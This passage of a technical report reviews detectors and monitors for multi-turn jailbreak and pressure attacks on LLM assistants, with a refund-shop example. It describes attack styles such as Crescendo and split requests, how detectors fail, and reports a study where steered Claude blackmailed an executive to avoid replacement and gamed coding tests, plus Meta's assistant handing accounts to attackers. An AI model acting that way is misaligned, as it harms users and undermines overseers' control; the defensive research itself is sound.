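*C*ₜ = *v*₁ · *w* + *v*₂ · *w* + … + *v*ₜ · *w*

The name suggests that the score depends on how the conversation moves, but most of the terms cancel. Suppose *a* · *w* is 0.2 at the start, then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after three turns. The changes are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, and 0.7 is simply 0.9 minus 0.2. In general

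*C*ₜ = (*a*ₜ − *a*₀) · *w*

so a user who approaches a forbidden request slowly gets the same score as one who reaches the same internal state in a single step. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the score does not retain the full path. Velocity matters only in training, where it affects which weights the probe learns. When they trained a second probe on total displacement instead, it missed two Crescendo attacks that the velocity probe caught, and the velocity probe raised one false alarm that the other avoided. They describe this comparison as preliminary.

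On Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe missed none of the test attacks in the insurance scenario, and on all three main models it detected every one of them within three turns. Llama Guard 4 missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation. A set of LLM-based firewalls let only 2.5% of attacks through, but they also removed the details the insurance agent was entitled to, so the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks.

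However, the test used only 80 conversations of 20 turns each, half of them for training. If the other half was evenly balanced, it contained about 20 harmless conversations. Even with no false alarms among those 20, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The published false-positive rate of 0.05% can't come from a set this size, because a single false alarm would make the rate 5%. The figure is most likely a proportion, 0.05, with a percent sign added by mistake.

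If a probe can identify every attack by the third of 20 turns, the attackers' messages must have differed from ordinary ones almost from the beginning. Catching such attacks early is useful to a defender, but it is weak evidence that the probe would catch a customer who behaves normally for ten turns and then begins to wear the agent down.

Two further tests were more demanding. In the first, GPT-4o mini ran live attacks in styles absent from the probe's training, including Crescendo. With the threshold at zero, the probe caught all the Crescendo attacks within five turns. These attackers wanted the same private details in the same scenario, so the test covered a new style but not a new goal. In the second, attackers split forbidden requests on many subjects into harmless-looking parts. Accuracy averaged over the turns was 87% to 89% on the three main models, which is respectable given that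 no single message shows the purpose.

Taken with the Microsoft study, these results suggest that the blind spot comes at least partly from the training examples. However, a probe trained on one policy may be useless for another. Das and Fioretto trained a general harmfulness probe on 4,000 prompts, and its accuracy on the insurance attacks never exceeded 65%. They also compared the directions that marked a privacy violation in the insurance scenario and in a second scenario about scheduling, and found them almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0. The shop could not use either probe to protect its refund policy. Probes also became less accurate when the researchers moved them from a base model to a fine-tuned version of it, so operators should retrain them after every model update.

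The method's clearest advantage is that it adds little delay. The probe added 0.063 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard. But the main model has to process a message before the probe can stop it, so stopping a message took 632 milliseconds in total, compared with 549 for Llama Guard.

### Gradients on real conversations

A gradient is a different internal signal that shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make a particular reply more likely. The GradSafe detector pairs a user's message with a reply that begins "Sure" and calculates the gradient. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores the message by the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient for known harmful prompts. This requires a backward pass through the model, which normally happens only in training, so the operator needs even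 more access to the model than a probe requires.

Sheta and colleagues used the GradSafe detector to compare single and joined messages, as described earlier. They also ran it on windows of up to seven consecutive user messages, sliding each window along the conversation and keeping the highest score.

On the human-written attacks, a three-message window reached an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written on topics such as cooking and travel, but 0.76 against the real chats. The threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones, which would make the detector unusable.

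The two sets differ in more than realism. Most of the artificial conversations had two turns, while the real ones matched the attacks in length. Sheta and colleagues also deliberately kept some jailbreak templates and role-played safety tests in the real chats, so a few of the "false" alarms were probably correct. They don't report how many there were.

They repeated the test with 149 successful Crescendo attacks and with a second model. The table shows the AUROC against the real chats.

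| Messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Even the best result, 0.81, is modest in practice. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the real chats, the detector caught 51% of the human-written attacks. Sheta and colleagues suggest that longer windows did worse on Llama because harmless text dilutes the gradient from the harmful part, but that does not explain the results on Qwen.

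Most of the Crescendo scores are below chance. Length may explain some of this, because keeping only the highest message score tends to give longer conversations higher scores. Half of the Crescendo conversations had three user messages or fewer, while 63% of the real chats had more than three. But the AUROC was still only 0.32 when all the messages were scored together, which does not involve taking a maximum. The more important reason is probably that the detector, like Llama Guard, does not receive the model's replies.

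The researchers tried three remedies, and none improved on the three-message window. Subtracting a baseline for the surrounding context lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72. Removing directions typical of harmless conversation lowered it from 0.78 to 0.70 in a smaller pilot. Building the reference direction from multi-turn attacks lowered it from 0.78 to 0.75, but that pilot had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations. This last remedy resembles what worked for Das and Fioretto, and the test was too small to rule it out. For now, Sheta and colleagues advise operators to choose the window separately for each model.

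### Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The signals above are meant to detect harmful requests. Anthropic has also studied activations that correspond to emotions, which are more relevant to guilt, urgency and despair. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reports such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each of 171 emotions, the researchers asked the model to write short stories about characters feeling that emotion, without naming it. They averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get an emotion vector, which is a direction in the activations. They then removed from the vectors any patterns that also occur in neutral dialogues, and measured how strongly other texts activated each vector.

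The vectors respond to implied meaning as well as to emotional words. In messages that differed only in how much painkiller the user mentioned taking, activation of the "afraid" vector rose with the dose. A word list would give all of these messages the same score.

To check whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, it has to sum a list faster than any honest method allows, much like the task Usman gave to a far smaller model. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or used a shortcut that worked only on the test cases. The steering strength was 0.05 relative to the usual size of the activations.

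| Steering | Blackmail | Coding shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model took shortcuts about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from desperation and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*.

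A third test is closer to the shop's problem, because the user challenges the model's answer and the model can hold its position or give in. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. So steering towards calm reduced blackmail and cheating but increased sycophancy. An alarm triggered by low calm or high desperation might catch an agent about to cheat but miss one that kindly agrees to a refund it should refuse.

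Sofroniew and colleagues write that the probes "could potentially be deployed as real-time monitors", but they don't show this. Anthropic likewise says that a spike in desperation "could serve as an early warning". Neither reports a threshold, recall or false-positive rate. The closest evidence is a comparison of six versions of the blackmail scenario, each run 50 times, in which the "desperate" vector was more active in the versions that led to more blackmail. Steering changes the model's activations rather than just observing them, so it doesn't establish how often naturally occurring desperation comes before a harmful action.

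False alarms would probably be common. The "desperate" vector also became active when Claude noticed in an ordinary coding session that it had used much of its token allowance. The emotion vectors respond to a distressed user's message as well as to the model's own situation, so the grieving customer could set off this alarm as easily as he sets off a text-based one. A monitor could reduce false alarms by measuring only the assistant's replies, but it would have to measure throughout each reply, because the vectors reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a steady mood across the conversation.

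To find a steadier signal, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. However, the passages in natural documents that activated it most had little emotional content. Like the gradient detector, it succeeded on artificial conversations but not on real text.

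*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes how closely these patterns resemble human emotions, arguing that they alter the model's output but don't reorganise attention and motivation the way emotions do in animals. This matters little for monitoring, which only needs the pattern to be reliably linked to the behaviour.

One finding suggests that activations could provide a signal that text cannot. In some runs, steering the model towards desperation increased cheating while its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion. An LLM judge with the full transcript would have had no emotional cue to detect, though it could still have caught the shortcut in the code.

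### What activations add at present

An operator that runs its own model can use a probe as an inexpensive first check that scores every turn with almost no delay and passes suspicious conversations to a slower LLM judge. There is no good evidence yet that the probe would be more accurate than the judge. Das and Fioretto compared their probe with Llama Guard and a set of firewalls, but not with a strong general model that had the full transcript and the privacy policy. None of these studies measured how well internal signals detect guilt appeals or repeated requests.

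If the shop ran an open model, it could train a probe on some of its matched test conversations, run the probe and its text-based detector on the rest, and count the harmful conversations that only the probe caught. A probe that catches mostly the same conversations as the text-based detector may still save money as a first check, but it will not solve the problem of harmful conversations that the detector misses.

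## Setting thresholds and checking the detector

A detector, whether it works on text or on activations, usually gives each conversation a score, and the operator has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A labelled test set helps with that choice but can mislead in two ways. Attacks are usually far more common in the test set than in real traffic, and they may differ from the harmless conversations in ways unrelated to harm.

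### What a good result means when attacks are rare

Albrethsen and colleagues report that DeepContext had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86 on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. From these figures, the false-positive rate was about 3.5%. The detector caught about 174 attacks, which made up 86% of the roughly 203 conversations it flagged. The remaining 14%, about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, were false positives.

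Suppose, for illustration, that 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack. A million conversations would then contain 1,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 830 of them. It would also flag 3.5% of the other 999,000 conversations, which is about 35,000 false alarms. About 2% of its alerts would be correct, so a reviewer would open about 43 conversations for each attack found.

The detector is no worse than it was in the test. Its precision falls from 86% to 2% because the test had about four harmless conversations for each attack and the traffic has 999. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *π* is the share of conversations that are attacks, then

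precision = *rπ* ÷ (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

For half the alerts to be right, the two terms in the bracket must be equal, so *f* would have to be about 0.083%. A test with 800 harmless conversations is too small to confirm that rate, because a single false alarm would already put the measured rate at 0.125%. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 3,600 harmless conversations to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector's true rate is below 0.083%.

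### Adding a second check or raising the threshold

An operator can send every alert to a slower, more accurate check and act only on the alerts that the check confirms, or it can raise the detector's threshold. The table shows the effect on the same million conversations. The first row uses only DeepContext's figures, and the others also use invented rates.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
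|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext's published setting | 830 | 35,400 | 2% |
| Second check keeps 90% of the hits and 5% of the false alarms | 747 | 1,770 | 30% |
| Second check keeps 90% of the hits and 30% of the false alarms | 747 | 10,600 | 7% |
| Stricter threshold, with 50% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

The two rows with a second check differ only in how many of the first detector's false alarms the second check repeats. Conversations that one detector wrongly flagged are harder than average to classify, so an LLM judge that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary conversations might wrongly flag 30% of these. The team should therefore test the second check on the first detector's false alarms. A stricter threshold adds no running cost, but in this example it misses half the attacks.

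Anthropic uses a second check to detect people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version in which a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a model that uses roughly three times as much compute. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests. They set the second so that the larger model, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user from getting an answer.

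A later version uses a probe for the first stage. When Anthropic ran it in the background on production traffic, it flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million. Even if all of those flags were wrong, there would be about a seventieth as many false alarms as in the DeepContext example. But a question about making a nerve agent stands out from ordinary traffic much more than a plea for a refund does, so a shop should not expect to match this figure.

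*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade with two thresholds. The probe's classification is final when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and an LLM classifies the cases in between. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the LLM alone, though the error bars were wide. The cascade uses less compute than sending every case to the LLM, but the LLM doesn't review false alarms above the upper threshold. Where attacks are rare, an operator would have to set that threshold very high or send every case above the lower one for review.

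### Choosing the threshold on real conversations

A detector whose threshold was set on a benchmark can flag most real conversations. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold for CRA-Net, their trained detector, at the score where it caught 90% of the attacks in their artificial conversations. At that threshold, it flagged 80% of 1,000 chats that users had shared online. CRA-Net DA, the version corrected for attack type, flagged all of them.

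They therefore recommend that the operator first pick a threshold that flags at most 1% of real harmless chats, then measure how many attacks the detector still catches. With its threshold set this way, CRA-Net caught 64% of the benchmark's attacks. The advice is sound, and operators could follow it using their own logs.

Their main result for CRA-Net DA is less reliable. They report that it caught every attack in the benchmark and flagged none of the 1,000 chats at a threshold of 0.492, but caught only 90% of attacks at 0.476. Raising a threshold can't increase the number of attacks caught, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run. They also report that every chat was flagged at 0.476. All 1,000 scores therefore lie within 0.016 of each other, and a small change in the scoring could bring back every false alarm.

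They also chose the threshold and counted false alarms on the same 1,000 chats, after removing any that contained unsafe keywords. Both choices make the false-positive rate look lower than it would be in use. The Gemini probe team avoided the first problem by choosing thresholds on different kinds of data from those in the final test. When comparing thresholds, the team gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts.

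### When length gives the answer away

A detector can score well on a test for the wrong reason. One set of conversations built from the CoSafe prompts has 750 gradual attacks of three user turns each and 1,050 comparison conversations of one user turn each. Mishra and colleagues point out that a program that only counts turns separates the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.0).

Their weighted sum of signals, which cannot understand text, scored 0.9999 on this test but did far worse than chance when tested against ordinary chats of the same length. GPT-4o mini, which judged the full transcripts, scored only 0.66, probably because many of the one-turn conversations that the test counts as negatives are direct attacks. A judge looking for harm had reason to flag both groups.

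DeepContext's test has a milder version of the problem. The median attack had seven turns and the median harmless conversation had four. The detector doesn't receive a turn count, but it produces a new score at every turn, so a longer conversation has more chances to cross the threshold. Albrethsen and colleagues give no results for multi-turn conversations of equal length.

In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how much of a detector's accuracy remains when length no longer helps. They used Llama 3.1 8B to run 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four LLMs, including Llama 3.1 8B itself. Each attack lasted up to eight turns, and an LLM judge rated about 70% of them successful.

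The researchers turned each message into a list of numbers and treated the conversation as a path from one list to the next. They measured features of this path, including its total length, the timing of its unusual jumps and the longest steady decline in any one number. Simple classifiers then used these features to predict whether the attack had succeeded.

The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, and removing the turn count from the features made almost no difference. Successful attacks ended as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran for all eight turns. Longer conversations have longer paths, so path length gave the classifiers the same information as the turn count.

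Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each of them to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they converted each AUROC to a distance *d* between the two groups, using

AUROC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a distance of 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so shape accounts for 0.74² ÷ 3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. This is only a rough estimate. The formula assumes normally distributed features, whereas every failed attack had exactly eight turns, and the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations.

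Some of the remaining signal appears early. The table shows AUROC for one of the classifiers and for Llama Guard 4 as the researchers removed turns from the end of the conversations.

| Turns available | Path classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

After two turns, the path classifier already had more than half of its final margin over chance. Ozmen and Majumdar conclude that a monitor could use these features to flag attacks in progress, but their test contained no harmless conversations. It measured whether a classifier can predict which attacks will succeed, not whether it can tell an attacker from a customer. The comparison with Llama Guard has the same flaw, because it counted flagging a failed attack as an error, although an operator would want that alert.

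The six-turn limit also excluded most of the successful attacks. Only about 640 of some 5,240 lasted that long, so the early signal comes from these slower attacks. Part of that signal might reflect which model was under attack. Success rates ranged from 48% to 81% across the four models, so a classifier that recognized a model's style of reply would beat chance without learning anything about the attack.

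### When the source or the wording gives the answer away

Attacks and harmless conversations often come from different datasets, which differ in formatting, subject and style. Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, measured the effect of these differences using single prompts in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

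A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual kind of test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, the AUROC fell to 0.912. This means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in the first test and about 88 in the second.

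A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset often reveals whether a prompt is malicious. This can explain only part of the gap, because an average gap of 12.5 percentage points remained on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried several standard corrections, including reweighting the training examples, but none closed the gap.

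The 0.912 may be slightly too low because it pools scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points, so pooling can't explain the whole drop.

DeepContext's test took its attacks from six collections and its harmless conversations from four others, so each collection supplied only one class, as in Fomin's single-class datasets. Some of DeepContext's accuracy could therefore come from recognising a collection's style. Its 3.5% false-positive rate also may not hold for a shop's customers. Albrethsen and colleagues mention false alarms in conversations where the assistant makes complex tool calls, and a shop's support assistant routinely makes tool calls to look up orders and issue refunds.

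Shared templates cause a narrower version of the same problem. Mishra and colleagues generated their first benchmark from 75 templates, and its most common user message appeared 200 times. They split the data by conversation, so the same sentence could appear in both the training and test sets. This helps explain why CRA-Net's near-perfect AUROC fell to 0.829 after GPT-4o mini reworded the templates.

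Even the lower figure may overstate the detector's performance, because each template had eight new versions and the training and test conversations drew on the same pool of old and new versions. A stricter test would put all versions of a template in either the training set or the test set.

### Attack types that were missing from training

Attackers can also use a method that the detector's developers did not anticipate. To simulate this, Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on four types of attack and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each type in turn. The table compares the AUROC from these tests with that of a version trained on all five types.

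| Type of attack tested | CRA-Net, all types in training | CRA-Net, this type left out | CRA-Net DA, this type left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a request into harmless parts | 0.905 | 0.339 | 0.259 |
| Wearing down the model's refusals | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Collecting details about a person | 0.971 | 0.418 | 0.511 |
| Building up an unrestricted persona | 0.864 | 0.745 | 0.705 |
| Hiding a request among long harmless messages | 0.974 | 0.636 | 0.762 |
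| Mean | 0.942 | 0.628 | 0.647 |

The mean of about 0.65 combines very different results. CRA-Net DA ranked every conversation correctly when the missing type was wearing down refusals, but averaged only 0.56 on the other four. It ranked most split requests as less dangerous than their harmless counterparts. An attacker can choose the method that works, so the lowest figure matters more to a defender than the mean.

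Distance from the opening topic had already separated this type perfectly. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence for a shop worried about a customer who keeps asking about his coat and never changes the subject.

More varied training does seem to help. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on only two types, the mean for the three types left out of training was 0.384. When they trained it on four types and tested it on the one left out, the mean for those same three types was 0.586, and the mean for all five types was 0.628.

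Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which were not trained on this benchmark, scored at least 0.979 on every type, so the text contained enough evidence to detect the attacks. CRA-Net's low scores therefore reflect what it had learned. For this reason, Mishra and colleagues do not recommend it as a general guardrail against unfamiliar attacks.

### A protocol for testing a detector

The shop can start with its matched test conversations, in which each forbidden request has a harmless twin. The same people should write both conversations in a pair, using the same number of turns and messages of similar length. Before testing the detector, the team can score every conversation by its number of turns and, separately, by its number of words. If either count gives an AUROC far from 0.5, the team needs to rewrite the conversations. If it trains on some of them, it should keep each pair and all its rewordings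 on the same side of the train/test split.

The team should keep some types of attack out of development. For example, it could tune the detector on guilt appeals and repeated requests, and save hints and false claims of authority for the final test. The same applies to an LLM judge, because examples in its instructions work much like training data. The team should report recall for each type of attack and highlight the lowest.

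The shop needs a random sample of its own traffic to measure the false-positive rate, with no keyword filter to remove the awkward cases. Someone has to read the conversations that the detector flags, because a few may be real attacks. A random sample will probably contain few bereaved, frightened or furious customers, so the team should collect extra harmless conversations with such customers and report their false-positive rate separately, as it would for dialect groups. If the detector flags none of 300 such conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

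Turns to detection needs a careful definition because papers count it differently. Albrethsen and colleagues count the turns before the alert, so lower is better, while Mishra and colleagues count the turns left after it, so higher is better. On Mishra and colleagues' first benchmark, CRA-Net DA left 3.65 of eight turns and plain CRA-Net left 1.83, but CRA-Net DA also flagged 29% of the harmless conversations, compared with 1% for plain CRA-Net. A detector may alert earlier simply because it raises more alerts, so the team should compare detectors at the same false-positive rate.

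A more useful measure is the share of all attacks that the detector flags before the assistant gives in. For the customer with the coat, the detector would have to flag the conversation before the agent agrees to an exception in the fourth turn on Monday. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 100 such conversations before the agent agrees and another 30 afterwards. Its recall is 70%, but the shop has a chance to prevent the exception in only 40% of the conversations.

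The team should then convert the false-positive rate into alerts per day. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, DeepContext's published rate would produce about 350 false alarms, which would take more than 17 hours to review at three minutes each. If staff have two hours, they can review 40 alerts, so the threshold should be the score that the top 0.4% of recent conversations exceed, which the team can find without labels. The team can then use the test conversations to measure recall at that threshold. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the shop receives ten a day, so even if the detector caught them all, 30 of the 40 alerts would be false alarms.

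Some days can also bring many more alerts than the daily average. When a courier loses a van full of parcels, hundreds of customers may write angrily and repeatedly the same morning, all with good reason. The team should replay a day like that through the detector before deciding how many alerts its staff can handle.

The shop should repeat the test after any change to the main model, the detector, the software that connects them or the refund policy. Even a small change may make a threshold unreliable. In Mishra and colleagues' test, the score at which CRA-Net caught 90% of attacks fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when only the wording of the conversations changed. If the detector has changed, the team can rerun the saved conversations and compare the scores directly. If the main model has changed, the team also has to generate new replies, because the saved ones show how the old model responded to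 pressure. The team should also write some new conversations for each round, because repeatedly adjusting the detector after seeing the results will gradually fit it to that test.

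## Deciding when and how to intervene

When a score crosses the threshold, the shop still has to decide when and how to act. If it steps in too soon, it turns away customers who have done nothing wrong, but by the time it is certain, the assistant may already have given out an address or paid a refund.

### The turn that completes the harm

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats deciding when to intervene as a stopping problem, in which a decision-maker watches events one at a time and chooses when to act. At each turn, the paper's monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far, the user's new message and the model's proposed reply. It then either passes the reply to the user or blocks it and ends the conversation.

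The best moment to block is the closure turn, *t*\*. This is the first turn at which sending the proposed reply would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. A harmless conversation has no closure turn. If the monitor blocks a harmful conversation at turn *η*, the block is on time when *η* equals *t*\*, early when *η* is smaller and too late when it is larger. Late blocks, early blocks and blocks on harmless users each have their own cost. In one version of the formula, the cost of an early block shrinks as it gets closer to the closure turn:

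early cost = *c* × (1 − *η*/*t*\*)

This example shortens the earlier one, in which someone pieces together another customer's address, from eight questions to five. The fourth reply would complete the address, but a courier checking her delivery round might ask the same questions. The table uses invented costs, with *c* set to 4.

| Monitor blocks at | User wants the address | User is a courier |
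|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Turn 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Turn 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Turn 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Turn 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Never | 20 | 0 |

At turn 2, the monitor estimates a 10% chance that the user is trying to get the address. Blocking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. Waiting has no expected loss yet, because the proposed reply gives only the delivery day. By turn 4, the estimate has risen to 40% and the proposed reply contains the house number. Sending it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8, compared with 0.6 × 5 = 3 for blocking, so the monitor blocks it.

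This is also why the monitor reads the proposed reply. A monitor that reads only the questions has to predict what the model will answer. If the model had answered the fourth question by referring the user to the delivery app, the reply would have revealed nothing and the monitor could have let it through.

Early blocks carry a penalty because the snooper and the courier look alike at turn 2. The shop loses little by turning away a snooper then, but a monitor that learns to do so will turn away couriers too.

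### How well TurnGate finds that turn

To get training data, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, adapting each question to earlier answers. They collected 20 conversations per goal, or 8,000 in total, and marked the closure turn in each. The dataset also has 8,000 harmless conversations, based on 400 goals that share the technical vocabulary. They kept all conversations with the same goal on the same side of the train/test split, so the test used about 60 goals of each kind that were not in the training data.

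TurnGate is a version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. It was trained first on the turn labels and then with rewards that penalized blocking early, late or wrongly. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked on time | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reward training | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
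| Same model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, whole conversation and proposed reply | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks before they succeeded. About half of those blocks were early, coming on average a little less than halfway to the closure turn. Reward training mostly made the monitor quicker to block. It cut misses by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points became early blocks and only 7 became blocks on time.

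The monitor trained with closure-turn labels blocked one harmless conversation in six. That is far too many where attacks are rare, but ordinary conversations should trigger it less often because the test's harmless conversations were designed to resemble attacks. Labelling the closure turn clearly helped, since the monitor trained only on whole-conversation labels blocked 39% of the harmless conversations, although it missed fewer attacks.

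It is less clear whether reading the proposed reply helps. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it had the reply than when it had only the user's messages, although it also blocked half as many harmless conversations. Its instructions differed between the two set-ups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reply.

TurnGate also misses far more attacks in subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 12% of chemistry attacks and 50% of cybersecurity attacks. One trained only on cybersecurity missed 21% of cybersecurity attacks and 41% of chemistry attacks. A shop that wanted to protect customers' addresses would need its own training examples.

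In the hardest test, the attacker could back up after a block and try another route. It succeeded on 26% of the goals with five attempts and on just under 68% with 25, compared with about 77% against one of the stronger alternative defenses. Ending a conversation therefore gives limited protection if the same person can start another, so an operator should count blocks per account as well as per conversation.

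### Why emotional pressure may have no completing turn

An address collected in parts is complete once the last part arrives. But the customer who wants a refund on his old coat makes his whole request in his first message, and his fourth adds only insistence. If the shop replayed the conversation ten times, the agent might give in at turn 2 in one run, at turn 4 in another and never in a third.

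Intervening before an agent acts is better than labeling the turn in which it agrees, because by that turn the pressure has already worked. If a shop's agent is pressured into agreeing to a refund on Monday and saves a note, the shop loses no money until the refund goes out on Tuesday. A check on the refund can still prevent the loss, and the note needs a check too.

Some harms don't end in an action the operator can pause. For example, a person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months while the conversations grow darker, without any single reply completing the harm. A monitor that intervenes only at a closure turn, when the harm is completed, could therefore act too late.

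### Responses short of ending the conversation

TurnGate can only pass or block. Shen and colleagues leave to future work replies that support the user while redirecting a harmful aim. An operator has other options, and those that do less harm to harmless users need weaker evidence of an attack. If a response does harm *c* to a harmless user and prevents harm *b* when the user is an attacker, it is worth using when the chance of an attack is above *c* ÷ (*c* + *b*). The table uses the earlier values of 5 for the harm of blocking a harmless user and 20 for the harm of a successful attack. The other harm values are invented.

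| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Harm prevented | Worth using above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.2 | 4 | 4.8% |
| Staff approval before the action | 1 | 18 | 5.3% |
| Ending the conversation | 5 | 20 | 20% |

If only 2% of alerts are right, as in the earlier example of a detector on real traffic, none of these is justified, and the shop should only log the conversation more closely.

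Closer logging doesn't interrupt the customer, but it protects people only if a person or a later check uses the record. ChatGPT now does something similar for serious risks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that the system keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. It also changed the model's training, so the figures don't show how much the notes contributed.

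A clarifying question works best when the shop can check the answer. The assistant could ask for an order number or the name of the colleague who promised the refund. Asking about motives is less useful, because a dishonest customer can make up a good one. Unlike a block, though, a question still lets the courier explain herself and carry on.

The shop could also give a second copy of the model the request, the refund policy and any facts that the shop's own systems confirm, but not the pleas or the assistant's earlier replies. If this copy refuses a refund that the first is about to grant, something in the history probably made the difference, and a member of staff should review the case before the refund goes out. The Microsoft experiment described earlier offers some indirect support for this, because its probes usually classified more of a harmful reply as harmful once the earlier turns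 were removed. But nobody has shown that it works for refunds. It would also be the wrong check for someone assembling an address, because the evidence is in the history that the second copy doesn't see. And the second copy must receive the purchase date, or it might refuse the grieving man's legitimate return.

Human review can weigh context that a score leaves out. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI handles possible violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it alongside the surrounding messages and consider any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, and users can appeal against its decisions. The process is a model for organising review, but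 OpenAI publishes no error rates for any of the steps, so it isn't evidence that review works.

Reducing the assistant's permissions lets the customer keep talking to it. It can still answer questions and look up his order, but it can't issue a refund without a member of staff's approval. If the alert was wrong, an honest customer waits a little longer for his refund.

### A permission check that failed at Meta

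The Instagram takeovers through Meta's AI support assistant happened in spring 2026. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta had in March given the assistant the power to handle account problems "from start to finish", including password resets. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member.

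The incident, often described as social engineering, involved little of the pressure that a conversation-level detector is designed to detect. The developer Willison (2026) describes a video in which the attacker makes a short, polite request and the assistant carries it out. A detector that scored guilt, urgency or repetition would have found nothing to flag.

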